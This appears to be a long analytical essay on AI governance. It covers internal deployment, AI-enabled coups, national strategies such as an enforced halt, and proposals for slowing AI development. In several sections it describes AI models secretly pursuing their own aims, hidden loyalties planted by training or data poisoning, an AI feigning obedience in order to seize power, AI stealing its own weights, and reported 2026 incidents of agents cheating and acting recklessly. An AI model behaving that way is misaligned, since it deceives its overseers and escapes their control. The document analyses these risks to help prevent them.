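A year before these incidents, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that the most dangerous period may come before release. A company's best model is first available only inside the company, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and with access to code, computing power and even its own successor. Outsiders can't see what it can do or who is using it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

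Stix and colleagues trace two dangers to this stage. The first is loss of control. If a model secretly pursues its own aims and the company uses it for research, it could gather resources and influence the design of later models. The second is that the few people with access gain power nobody outside knows about, which could eventually let them undermine democratic institutions. For example, an employee who can change a model's standing instructions could tell it always to act in his own interest.

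Using AI to do AI research speeds up both concentration of power and loss of control, because each model helps to build a next one that is even better at research. Suppose a company keeps its newest model to itself for six months, and the model triples the speed of its research. The company makes 18 months of progress at the old rate while rivals without such a model make six, so its lead grows by a year. If its staff used to review every change and can't review any more than before, two thirds of the changes now go into the next model without human review.

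It also makes secrecy more attractive. Selling access earns money but lets competitors examine the model, so a company that expects to win everything by being first may prefer to keep its best systems for research. Delaying public release then lengthens the period in which both dangers grow, even if the company calls the delay a precaution.

The July attack supports part of this argument. In 2025, Stix and colleagues could only suppose that models inside a company had weaker safeguards, and OpenAI has now confirmed that this was true in its tests. The attack provides no evidence about the second danger, because nobody directed the agents, but it does show how much an insider could have done by directing them.

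Apollo's remedies include testing models for secret aims before internal use, tighter rules on who may use them, an internal oversight board, and reports to government agencies. Giving the whole company access to a model creates more opportunities for misuse or theft, but limiting access to senior leaders, as Stix and colleagues point out, leaves almost nobody to hold those leaders to account.

### What wider use reveals

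If the stage before public release is so dangerous, releasing models sooner might be safer. Stix and colleagues note that companies often release a model to outsiders in stages, learn from how people use it and adjust the safeguards. Users try things that no internal tester thought of. A company that holds its model back misses that information and may keep trusting a faulty system with its own research.

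Internal tests missed a great deal in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. AISI's runs exposed the same model's behaviour under different conditions, and Hugging Face detected the July attack several days before OpenAI did. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

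The evidence that public use would have revealed these faults is much weaker. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Claude Opus 4.7 was publicly available by May, but Anthropic didn't learn that the model had attacked a real company until July, when it searched old test records. Customers' safeguards can also hide a fault by blocking the harmful action before anyone sees it. Early release may still be a good way to discover how people misuse a model or where it fails at everyday work. But varied testing by outsiders seems to be better at finding reckless behaviour in long, difficult tasks, and it doesn't require giving the model to everyone.

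Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. This access lets outsiders see more of what happens inside the company before a model's release, so it should help most against loss of control. It does less about concentration of power, because an evaluator can report what a model can do while the company's leaders remain the only people who can use it.

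## AI-enabled coups: exclusive access and concentration of power

Rulers and those who want to overthrow them both need soldiers and officials who will obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this need. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group or even one person could seize a country without persuading anyone else to help.

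"Coup" here includes an elected leader dismantling the checks on his own power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI wouldn't have to replace a whole army to change this. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, which kept everyone else from intervening.

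### What would make a coup easier

The most direct route to an AI-enabled coup is AI that openly obeys one office-holder. Suppose an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival country is rising. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law but, in the rush, never settle which comes first. If he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out where soldiers would have refused. This could happen without anyone planning it, because correct behaviour is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the head of state and the courts may disagree about what the law requires, and the robots would have to follow one of them.

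An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army or a ministry but secretly favours one person, most likely the head of the company that built it. He could tell his company's AI research systems to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and so on until a loyal system ended up in military equipment. If AI had already replaced the company's engineers, no human would have seen this happen. The army's auditors might also miss the loyalty, particularly if their AI was weaker than the company's. Outsiders might also plant a loyalty by tampering with training data. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, examines this possibility.

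Exclusive access means that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else for purposes such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy. It doesn't require the army to use AI. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer organisations to build the strongest models as costs rise, or as governments merge projects for security. Access may also narrow within each organisation. A company might keep its most dangerous capabilities from most of its staff, while its chief executive demands unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, the company may no longer employ the researchers who used to have access. Whoever has the best AI can also use it to hide a loyalty in an AI system, or to work out how to get obedient systems adopted.

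### A head of state and a company

*AI-Enabled Coups* illustrates these dangers with short scenarios. In one, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gets personal access to a huge AI workforce. He uses it to help his party win landslide elections with carefully targeted messages, to watch the population, and to find legal cases against his opponents. The AI workforce then carries out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him, even though he has not used any robot soldiers.

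In the company scenario, AI takes over a company's AI research and then the rest of its work, making years of technological progress in months. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital.

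The company scenario needs a much larger advance in technology, including robots that can run an industrial economy. The head of state already has legal authority and mainly needs AI for political advice, surveillance and hacking, so that scenario seems closer to what AI can do now.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hadshar answered the objection that armies buy new technology slowly. She pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only about four or five years, because the Americans feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first. Slow buying worries her more than it reassures her, because an army that has avoided AI for years will have little practice in vetting it and might then adopt it all at once in a crisis.

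### Evidence and argument

The case that AI could enable coups rests almost entirely on argument. Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all their risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than anything available when they published in April 2025. They call the risk alarmingly high but give no probability. The historical claim that past coups and dictatorships depended on many people's cooperation has the best support.

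There is some experimental evidence that AI models can have hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that escape black-box audits, which examine a model only from the outside. It also reports that a deployed model from a leading developer systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior alone doesn't show that anyone intended it, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone gave the model deliberately and did not disclose. None of this evidence shows that a loyalty could survive several generations of models and a military inspection.

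Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a mild form of exclusive access. It was far from enough to overthrow a government, but it shows that a company can have good reasons for restricting a powerful capability to a small group.

### How delay changes the gap

A group can overpower everyone else only if its AI is much stronger than theirs. The most useful measure of this danger is therefore the access gap, the difference between the best model a small group can use and the best model available to others. The date when a model first exists matters less. If everyone got the same strong model at the same time, companies, courts and opposition parties could use it to keep one another in check, whether that happened in 2027 or 2032.

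In this example, which uses invented numbers, company A is three months ahead of company B, and each company releases a model four months after its own staff start using it. The table shows the position after six months of each policy, with gaps measured in months of progress at the normal pace.

| Policy | Leading developer's lead over the next | Public's distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
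| No change | 3 | 4 |
| A withholds new models but keeps using and improving them | 3 | 7 |
| Both companies withhold new models in this way | 3 | 10 |
| A alone works at half speed | 0 | 2 |
| Both stop training but go on releasing finished models | 3 | 0 |
| Both stop training and go on releasing, but a military project that began level with A continues | 6 | 6 |
| One state project absorbs both companies and releases nothing | No rival left | 10 |

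When A withholds its models, the public can switch to B's, so it falls seven months behind instead of ten. The public loses this option if B withholds its models too. An industry-wide pause in deployment therefore raises the risk of concentrated power more than the same pause by one company, although it would do more to prevent misuse.

A general pause in training closes the gap between what the companies' staff and the public can use, because the companies release the models they have already finished and the public catches up after four months. But if the military is exempt, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause can backfire, everyone who might have kept up with it has to stop training. If the military project also took over the companies' idle chips and worked twice as fast, its lead would be 12 months instead of six.

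A slowdown by the leader alone narrows the gap until the rival catches up. If A stopped training for six months, B would end up three months ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China in this way. But a tie carries less risk of concentrated power than a long lead for either side, so this fear is a reason to end a slowdown once the rival has caught up, not to avoid one altogether. Axios added that Chinese open-weight models are pushing advanced capabilities beyond any single company's or government's control. This makes misuse harder to prevent, but it also makes it harder for anyone to keep exclusive access.

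When a company keeps its newest model for its own research, as in the earlier example, faster research also widens the gap between that model and the ones available to everyone else. If research ran at five times the normal pace, a four-month wait before release would amount to 20 months of progress at the normal pace. Slowing research would keep the gap smaller, which is a reason to do it even if every model is perfectly aligned.

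Government access can widen the gap too. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, described an American executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit a new model for government assessment. Officials then have 30 days to work with it before the developer shares it with anyone else. A month is a modest advantage now, but at the faster pace it would amount to five months of progress. A compulsory pause could give officials far more influence. The Daily Wire opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* opposed the senator's proposed pause, arguing that the government would have to decide who deserved an exception and that the largest companies would help write the rules. The piece is partisan, but anyone proposing a pause should be able to say who would be exempt.

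The effect of delay also depends on how people use the time, as in the invented example in the section on Bostrom. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help a coup, but a leader who already controls the strongest AI can use the delay to weaken those safeguards.

### Wide access also arms attackers

Releasing everything would be the simplest way to prevent exclusive access, but it would also give dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile governments. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing these capabilities with several trusted institutions, such as auditors, government safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature. If one institution tried to misuse its access, the others could notice and respond. The group would still be small enough to monitor.

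How widely to share access to AI depends on the capability. One proposal would share strategic and political advice widely, usually with the public, because it is mostly useful and is dangerous mainly when one side has a monopoly on it. The ability to design weapons would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. Hacking ability would go first to people who secure critical systems and then to a wider group. Anthropic followed roughly this order with Mythos Preview. Its restricted release gave fewer people access than a general release would have, but carried less risk of concentrating power than keeping the model entirely in-house.

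Their list of the capabilities most relevant to a coup omits biological weapons. This makes sense, because someone who wants to rule a country gains little from starting an epidemic in it. A developer can therefore block help with dangerous viruses without giving its leaders much political advantage. Preventing misuse and preventing a coup conflict much more over hacking, because the same skill can disable a hospital or take over an army's drones.

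### The trouble with perfect obedience

An AI system that always does what its commander wants would largely solve the problem of loss of control. But it would also remove the main obstacle to a coup, which is that human soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson and colleagues therefore want military AI to judge whether an order is legal, and sometimes to refuse it even when a commander insists it is legal.

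That means accepting some disobedience from a machine, and the law won't always determine what it should do. Developers could train it to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but those people could have intentions that nobody else knows about. If it defers to a committee instead, the committee could stage the coup, and if it interprets the text alone, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete answer, but recommend testing both the rules and the models on very many difficult cases, including absurd ones.

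It seems important to distinguish refusal from resistance. A robot that declines an illegal order but lets people switch it off is still under control in the most important sense. If it instead fights its commander because it has judged him a tyrant, it might be right, but nobody could correct it if it was wrong. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. The switch would need several keyholders, since otherwise a would-be dictator could use it to disable the weapons that refused to help him.

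An AI used to stage a coup may also only be pretending to obey. The person staging the coup would have to rely on it heavily, because most people would oppose him. A disloyal AI could help him take power and then take it from him. Preventing the coup would also prevent loss of control by this route.

### Remedies, and what they do about loss of control

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on what AI may do, technical measures to enforce those rules, and sharing knowledge and access among several institutions. Many of these measures would also help against an AI system with aims of its own. The table lists the main remedies, and its last column is based on how each remedy works.

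| Remedy | Use against a coup | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits with access to a model's internal workings and training data | Find hidden loyalties | Lowers it, since similar methods can find aims that nobody intended |
| Several people review code, and no executive can change a model alone | Makes a loyalty harder to insert | Lowers it, since AI systems also find it harder to tamper with their successors |
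| Logs and review of how staff use AI internally | Expose suspicious requests | Lowers it if reviewers also examine what the AI did |
| Reports on internal models to legislators and auditors | Reveal the size of the access gap | Lowers it, since outsiders learn of dangerous capabilities sooner |
| AI follows the law and refuses to help with a coup | Restores a check that soldiers and officials used to provide | Mixed, since the AI should also refuse to seize power itself but has to disobey some orders |
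| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Stop one company from controlling every weapon | Mixed, since one faulty model does less damage but competing suppliers may rush |
| Sharing strong capabilities among institutions | Prevents a monopoly | Mixed, since more people can spot faults but there are more copies to secure |
| Avoiding a single national AI project | Preserves rivals that can check one another | May raise it by encouraging a race |

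The measures in the first four rows are the easiest to justify because they reduce both dangers, whichever turns out to be larger. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff partly implements these measures. This access would be more useful against a coup if METR also checked how senior executives use the models.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single national project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and better protect model weights, including from an AI system trying to steal its own weights. But no outsider would have strong enough AI to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and without competitors the project would face no commercial pressure to share its best work. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralisation unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and would then want courts, legislators and preferably allied countries to oversee the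 project.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a powerful leader can't always remove the safeguards alone. For example, a government that buys AI from a company can't rewrite the contract by itself. They also expect the safeguards to deter many people who would seize power if it were easy. That seems right about opportunists, but the safeguards offer less protection against someone who already controls the courts and the companies.

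### Rule by a person or by an AI

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025), Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that rule by an AI would be less bad than rule by a human dictator. He argues that developers can train AI to be kind and watch it closely throughout, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty.

A comparison of human and AI takeovers should consider the kinds of person and AI that would seize power. Such a person would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seized power would have escaped human correction, but it might still have some of the good values its developers tried to give it. Davidson also gives reasons to think an AI takeover could be worse. Nobody knows what a future AI would care about, and training that rewards success at automated tasks may teach it to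 get things done without teaching it to be kind. A dictator whose power was already secure would have less reason to harm anyone.

One reader on the forum LessWrong replied to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that Davidson would be right if alignment was easy and wrong if it was hard, and expected training that rewards results to make it hard. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support that concern, since some models learned to cheat and act recklessly from tasks that rewarded success. But the incidents are weak evidence of how such a model would treat people if it ruled them.

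Another reader argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. People may still recover from a terrible regime, but they can't recover from extinction. A third reader answered that past dictators spared many people because they needed help. A ruler with capable AI wouldn't need anyone, and might replace most of humanity with machines he preferred.

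An AI takeover seems worse on average than a human dictatorship because it could cause extinction. But recovery from a human dictatorship is less certain than it used to be. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely, because a ruler could use AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future.

This comparison affects how long it makes sense to wait. That invented example treated all catastrophes as equally bad. In one version, waiting reduced loss of control but raised the risk of a human seizure of power by one percentage point a year, and the best delay was 4.6 years. Now count a human seizure of power as $h$ times as bad as the other catastrophes. The best delay becomes

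$$T=\frac{1}{0.3}\ln\frac{0.06}{0.01h+0.005}\text{ years}.$$

The best delay is 6.0 years if human rule is half as bad, 2.9 years if it is twice as bad, and about three and a half months if it is five times as bad. In the version where people use the delay to build checks on power, the best delay stays at 8.3 years whatever $h$ is. Philosophical disagreement about who would be the worse ruler therefore matters much less if the delay comes with effective safeguards against both.

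### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar agreed that coups are a serious danger but gave more weight than Davidson does to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening. She points out that people can sell their labour or withhold it, as in a general strike, which can force a government to listen. If AI can do all economically valuable work, most people lose that leverage.

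Governments would also depend less on their citizens for money. Hadshar compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of states funded by oil or minerals to neglect or exploit their people. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil, or because it still gets most of its revenue from ordinary taxpayers. The second explanation is more worrying, because a fully automated economy might provide almost all of a government's revenue.

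In the future she describes, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates using biased AI systems from big technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous state benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few wealthy people decide on foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes.

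Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people already have the vote, although they don't contribute through work. Hadshar agreed that values matter and said she didn't expect Americans to lose the vote. But she doubts that values alone are enough protection, since most people don't live in democracies and AI could quickly change what people believe. She also expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth. People who live on benefits may be comfortable, but they have little recourse if the government cuts those benefits.

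*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government, people's influence weakens even if nobody plans a takeover. Voting and consumer choice, among other controls, could become less effective. In this account, there may be no small group in charge at the end, so the result can look more like a slow loss of control than a dictatorship.

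The evidence for gradual concentration of power differs somewhat from the evidence for coups. Unequal wealth already buys political influence, and states that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens (the "resource curse"), though there are exceptions. But no economy has run without human labour, so nobody knows whether one that did would follow the pattern of oil states.

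Holding back a model from the public would do little to prevent this kind of concentration if companies could still use it to replace workers. Releasing it to everyone would not solve the problem either. Hadshar expects rich people to have far more computing power, so they could run millions of copies while most people ran a few. The difference in power could then be enormous even if the public got access without any delay. Pacing would probably help more than a short pause in deployment, because taxes, ownership and political institutions take years to change. It would have to slow the replacement of workers as well as the training of stronger models, since companies could keep replacing workers with existing models during a pause in training.

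## National strategies compared by the dangers each leaves open

A government that wants AI to develop more slowly has to consider what rival governments will do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies, mainly from a US perspective. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

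Each strategy gets a rating for loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian control. Authoritarian control is close to concentration of power, but it also covers a world that permanently adopts harmful values. War gets its own rating because a country could keep its AI under control and still provoke a nuclear-armed rival.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian control |
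|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher reached these ratings by reasoning about how each strategy would probably unfold, and they attach no probabilities to them.

### How each strategy produces its dangers

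An enforced halt starts with an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would then use it to stop the most advanced AI work, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think it was safe to continue. The risk of losing control would be low because nobody would build the systems most likely to escape control. Misuse would be low because the same monitoring would keep dangerous new capabilities from spreading. War would be less likely if each country could check that its rivals had stopped too. The risk of authoritarian control gets a medium rating because whoever supervises the world's AI chips could abuse that power.

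In the national project, the US government takes charge of American AI development and races to build superintelligence first. It then uses the superintelligence to gain a military or economic advantage large enough to stop every rival project. Barnett and Scher base this strategy on essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Amodei. A single well-guarded project could keep its models away from terrorists, so the risk of misuse is low. But AI systems would do the research on their own successors, and stopping to investigate a warning would use up the lead, so the risk of losing control is high. China or Russia might see the project as a bid for world domination and threaten war before it succeeded. If it did succeed, its leaders would have power over every other country, and their exclusive access to the AI would make a coup at home easier.

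Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, including China overtaking the United States and nuclear weapons still deterring a country that has superintelligence. The project has to avoid all seven to succeed. If, for illustration, it had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding them all would be about 48 percent.

Light regulation resembles the situation in 2025, when private companies ran AI development with little government involvement. The companies race one another, which keeps the risk of losing control high. The risk of misuse is also high because companies publish capable models or thieves steal them, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up, especially against biological weapons. China would find private development less alarming than a military project, so war is a medium risk. Power would be spread among several companies,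 which may make a dictatorship harder to establish, but one of them could still use AI to seize power. Barnett and Scher don't expect this arrangement to last, because governments will want more control once private models affect national security.

The fourth strategy resembles what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead, at first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by destroying data centres. If the threats work, everyone's AI stays fairly weak, which limits misuse and gives researchers more time. The risk of losing control is still medium, because countries that stopped fearing one another might rush to build superintelligence for profit. The risk of war is high because sabotage could escalate. The risk of authoritarian control is rated medium,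 presumably because neither side gains a decisive lead.

Sabotage also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for a rival government to see what they are doing and stop it in time.

### Stopping now or keeping the option

The spread of capable models makes misuse easier, and Barnett and Scher argue that it also raises the risk of losing control. Even a model that is useless as a weapon may help its new owners do AI research. A halt works only if everyone who can build advanced AI takes part, so each additional developer makes a halt harder to agree on and enforce. A developer that assesses an open-weight release only by the marginal risk of misuse could easily miss this effect.

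Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build an off switch for advanced AI development now, so that they can halt it when they are willing to. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call for a long worldwide ban on advanced AI development in *Resources for Chapter 13*, on their website. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they advise against merely keeping the option to halt open, because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

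In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty and explain why they expect misalignment. Developers create an AI system through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing goals into it. Nobody can reliably read those numbers to learn what the system is trying to do, or set them to give it a particular goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

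They also give practical reasons to stop early. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. While governments wait, chips spread to more places and states may build secret data centres. Dangerous models such as Mythos Preview already exist and would remain in use if training stopped now, so the low rating for misuse would also require limits on their use.

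### What an enforced halt involves

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run that used more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. Training some existing models took more computation than the ban's limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about four times as much.

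Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of about eight. They reason that setting the limit too low would inconvenience a few people, but setting it too high could kill everyone.

Inspectors could plausibly enforce such limits today, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a few companies control their production. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Finding the chips that already exist would be harder, particularly if some are in secret military sites. Scher (2025) also acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless AI work is hard to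 distinguish from dangerous work.

Counting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to

$$\frac{16}{3^t}$$

after $t$ years. It would reach a single chip after about two and a half years. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would reach those after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and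 intelligence work. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

They also concede that governments could misuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control it. The treaty would bind governments too, which should prevent the secret military projects that Bostrom feared. The United States and China would have to agree on every important decision, and other countries would have little say. Either of the two could block an amendment to relax the rules, but either could also withdraw with a year's notice. Bostrom's worry that a temporary pause could become permanent therefore applies mainly while both governments benefit from the pause.

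The low rating for war is doubtful for countries that stay outside the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, normally only after other measures had failed. The United States and China would be less likely to attack each other than under mutual sabotage, because they could inspect each other's facilities and would have an agreed way to settle disputes. A country that refused to join would face much the same threats as under mutual sabotage. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any government that understood the danger would want to join. That may be true, but the treaty also has to deal with governments that disagree about the danger.

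### Whether the ranking depends on loss of control

The ratings can be used to test whether the case for a halt depends on a high risk of losing control. A low rating counts as one point, a medium rating as two and a high rating as three, and the points for loss of control are multiplied by a weight. Someone who considers this danger negligible would give it a weight of zero, and someone who considers it twice as important as each of the others would give it two. A lower total is better.

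| Weight on loss of control | Halt, as rated | Halt, if war and authoritarian control are high | Sabotage | National project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The points are crude, but the halt would rank first without them. Barnett and Scher rate it at least as good as every other strategy on every danger, so it comes first even for someone who gives loss of control no weight. They also rate mutual sabotage at least as good as the national project on every danger. The halt ranks first because they give it a low risk of war and no more than a medium risk of authoritarian control.

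The third column shows the results if both of those ratings are too optimistic. The halt then beats sabotage only if loss of control is weighted more heavily than each of the other dangers, and it ties for last place if loss of control has a weight of zero. If only the war rating rises to high, the halt keeps its lead as long as loss of control has any weight above zero. A critic of the halt therefore has to show that it risks both war and oppression, or that governments could never achieve it.

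The two ratings also depend on how dangerous people believe AI to be. Barnett and Scher assume that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned system would kill everyone regardless of who built it. If alignment turned out to be easy, the winner would have an obedient superintelligence, so every government would have a strong reason to cheat on a halt or refuse to join. Enforcing the halt would then take more surveillance and force. The national project would also look worse in one respect, because its leaders would be more likely to get a system that helped them keep power.

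### The case for going ahead

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares support an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises, and that their ban would outlaw promising progress. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of a halt but don't rate this drawback, which may be the most important one to supporters of light regulation.

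Another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in Lawfare, identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence that alignment is hard, but only weak evidence that a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, because people stopped the agents. The reviewers are right that the book does not establish that extinction is nearly certain.

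Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power act on far smaller risks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a serious level of concern, though the survey only measures opinion.

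Whether a 10 percent risk justifies delay depends on what else people lose by waiting. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model, which counts ordinary deaths, is to launch at once. Binder's model leaves out ordinary deaths, and its best choice is to wait about 22 years if other threats carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. The comparison with nuclear power doesn't settle this disagreement, because delaying a reactor wouldn't delay a possible cure for ageing.

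Supporters of a national lead object instead that a government can't rely on its rivals to stop. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, endorsed the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as the most practical approach to national security in the age of AI, and sees it as a way to secure American leadership. The plan combines deterrence, limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and competition, all of which the United States could begin without waiting for a treaty. Unlike the national project in the table, it also relies on the threat of sabotage to discourage any country from racing too far ahead.

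The best safety argument for a lead is that it lets a country pause. Barnett and Scher accept that if the United States were far enough ahead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that such a pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. On Bostrom's assumptions, the first four months of a pause after a system exists would remove about 30 percent of the risk. If that is realistic, even a short lead is valuable, provided the government is willing to give it up. If alignment takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it may, a lead of a few months makes little difference.

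Light regulation is easier to defend as a safeguard against authoritarian control than against loss of control, because it leaves several companies able to check one another and doesn't require governments to track chips and researchers. Barnett and Scher reply that people can still seize power when there are several AI developers, for example through extortion, and they consider the overall effect unclear. Their table gives light regulation and the halt the same medium rating, so it doesn't much help someone who worries mainly about dictatorship choose between them.

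### Wars between smaller powers

Barnett and Scher's ratings for war cover only conflict between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, considers civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

Such wars could make people more likely to lose control of AI. A government that is losing may deploy a system before testing it properly. If a long war has left it short of officials and officers, it may also let AI take over intelligence work, coordination and some decisions. A misaligned system would then have secret information, the authority to give orders and fewer people checking its work. If it began to cause harm, outsiders might not find out, might blame a human enemy, or might be unable to reach the system and shut it down.

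The evidence so far covers only the beginning of this process. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that let a group of drones coordinate a strike. This shows an army giving AI more of the work during a war, but a human operator still chose the target, and nothing suggests that the software was misaligned. War could also make commanders more cautious, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably can lose a battle. AI might also help an overstretched government keep better records and supervise its forces.

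The argument also assumes that smaller states will have highly capable AI, which they could get from open-weight releases. Light regulation can therefore increase the risk of losing control through these releases as well as through competition between companies. The same pressures probably apply in wars between great powers. If so, Barnett and Scher's medium rating for loss of control under mutual sabotage is too low whenever the threats lead to fighting, and the low rating for a halt would be too low if the coalition had to go to war to enforce it.

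## Models of slower AI development: risk per month, risk per advance, and a rival

Governments could take a middle course between a worldwide halt and light regulation by letting companies keep building stronger models, but more slowly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the rule about nine-month-old models, published proposals for how the US government could do this. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the proposals in three papers that autumn. The papers give the most detailed account so far of how slowing down affects the risk of losing control.

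### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options, from the easiest to the hardest to carry out.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on stronger models | All computing power serves customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
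| Allow only older models in AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
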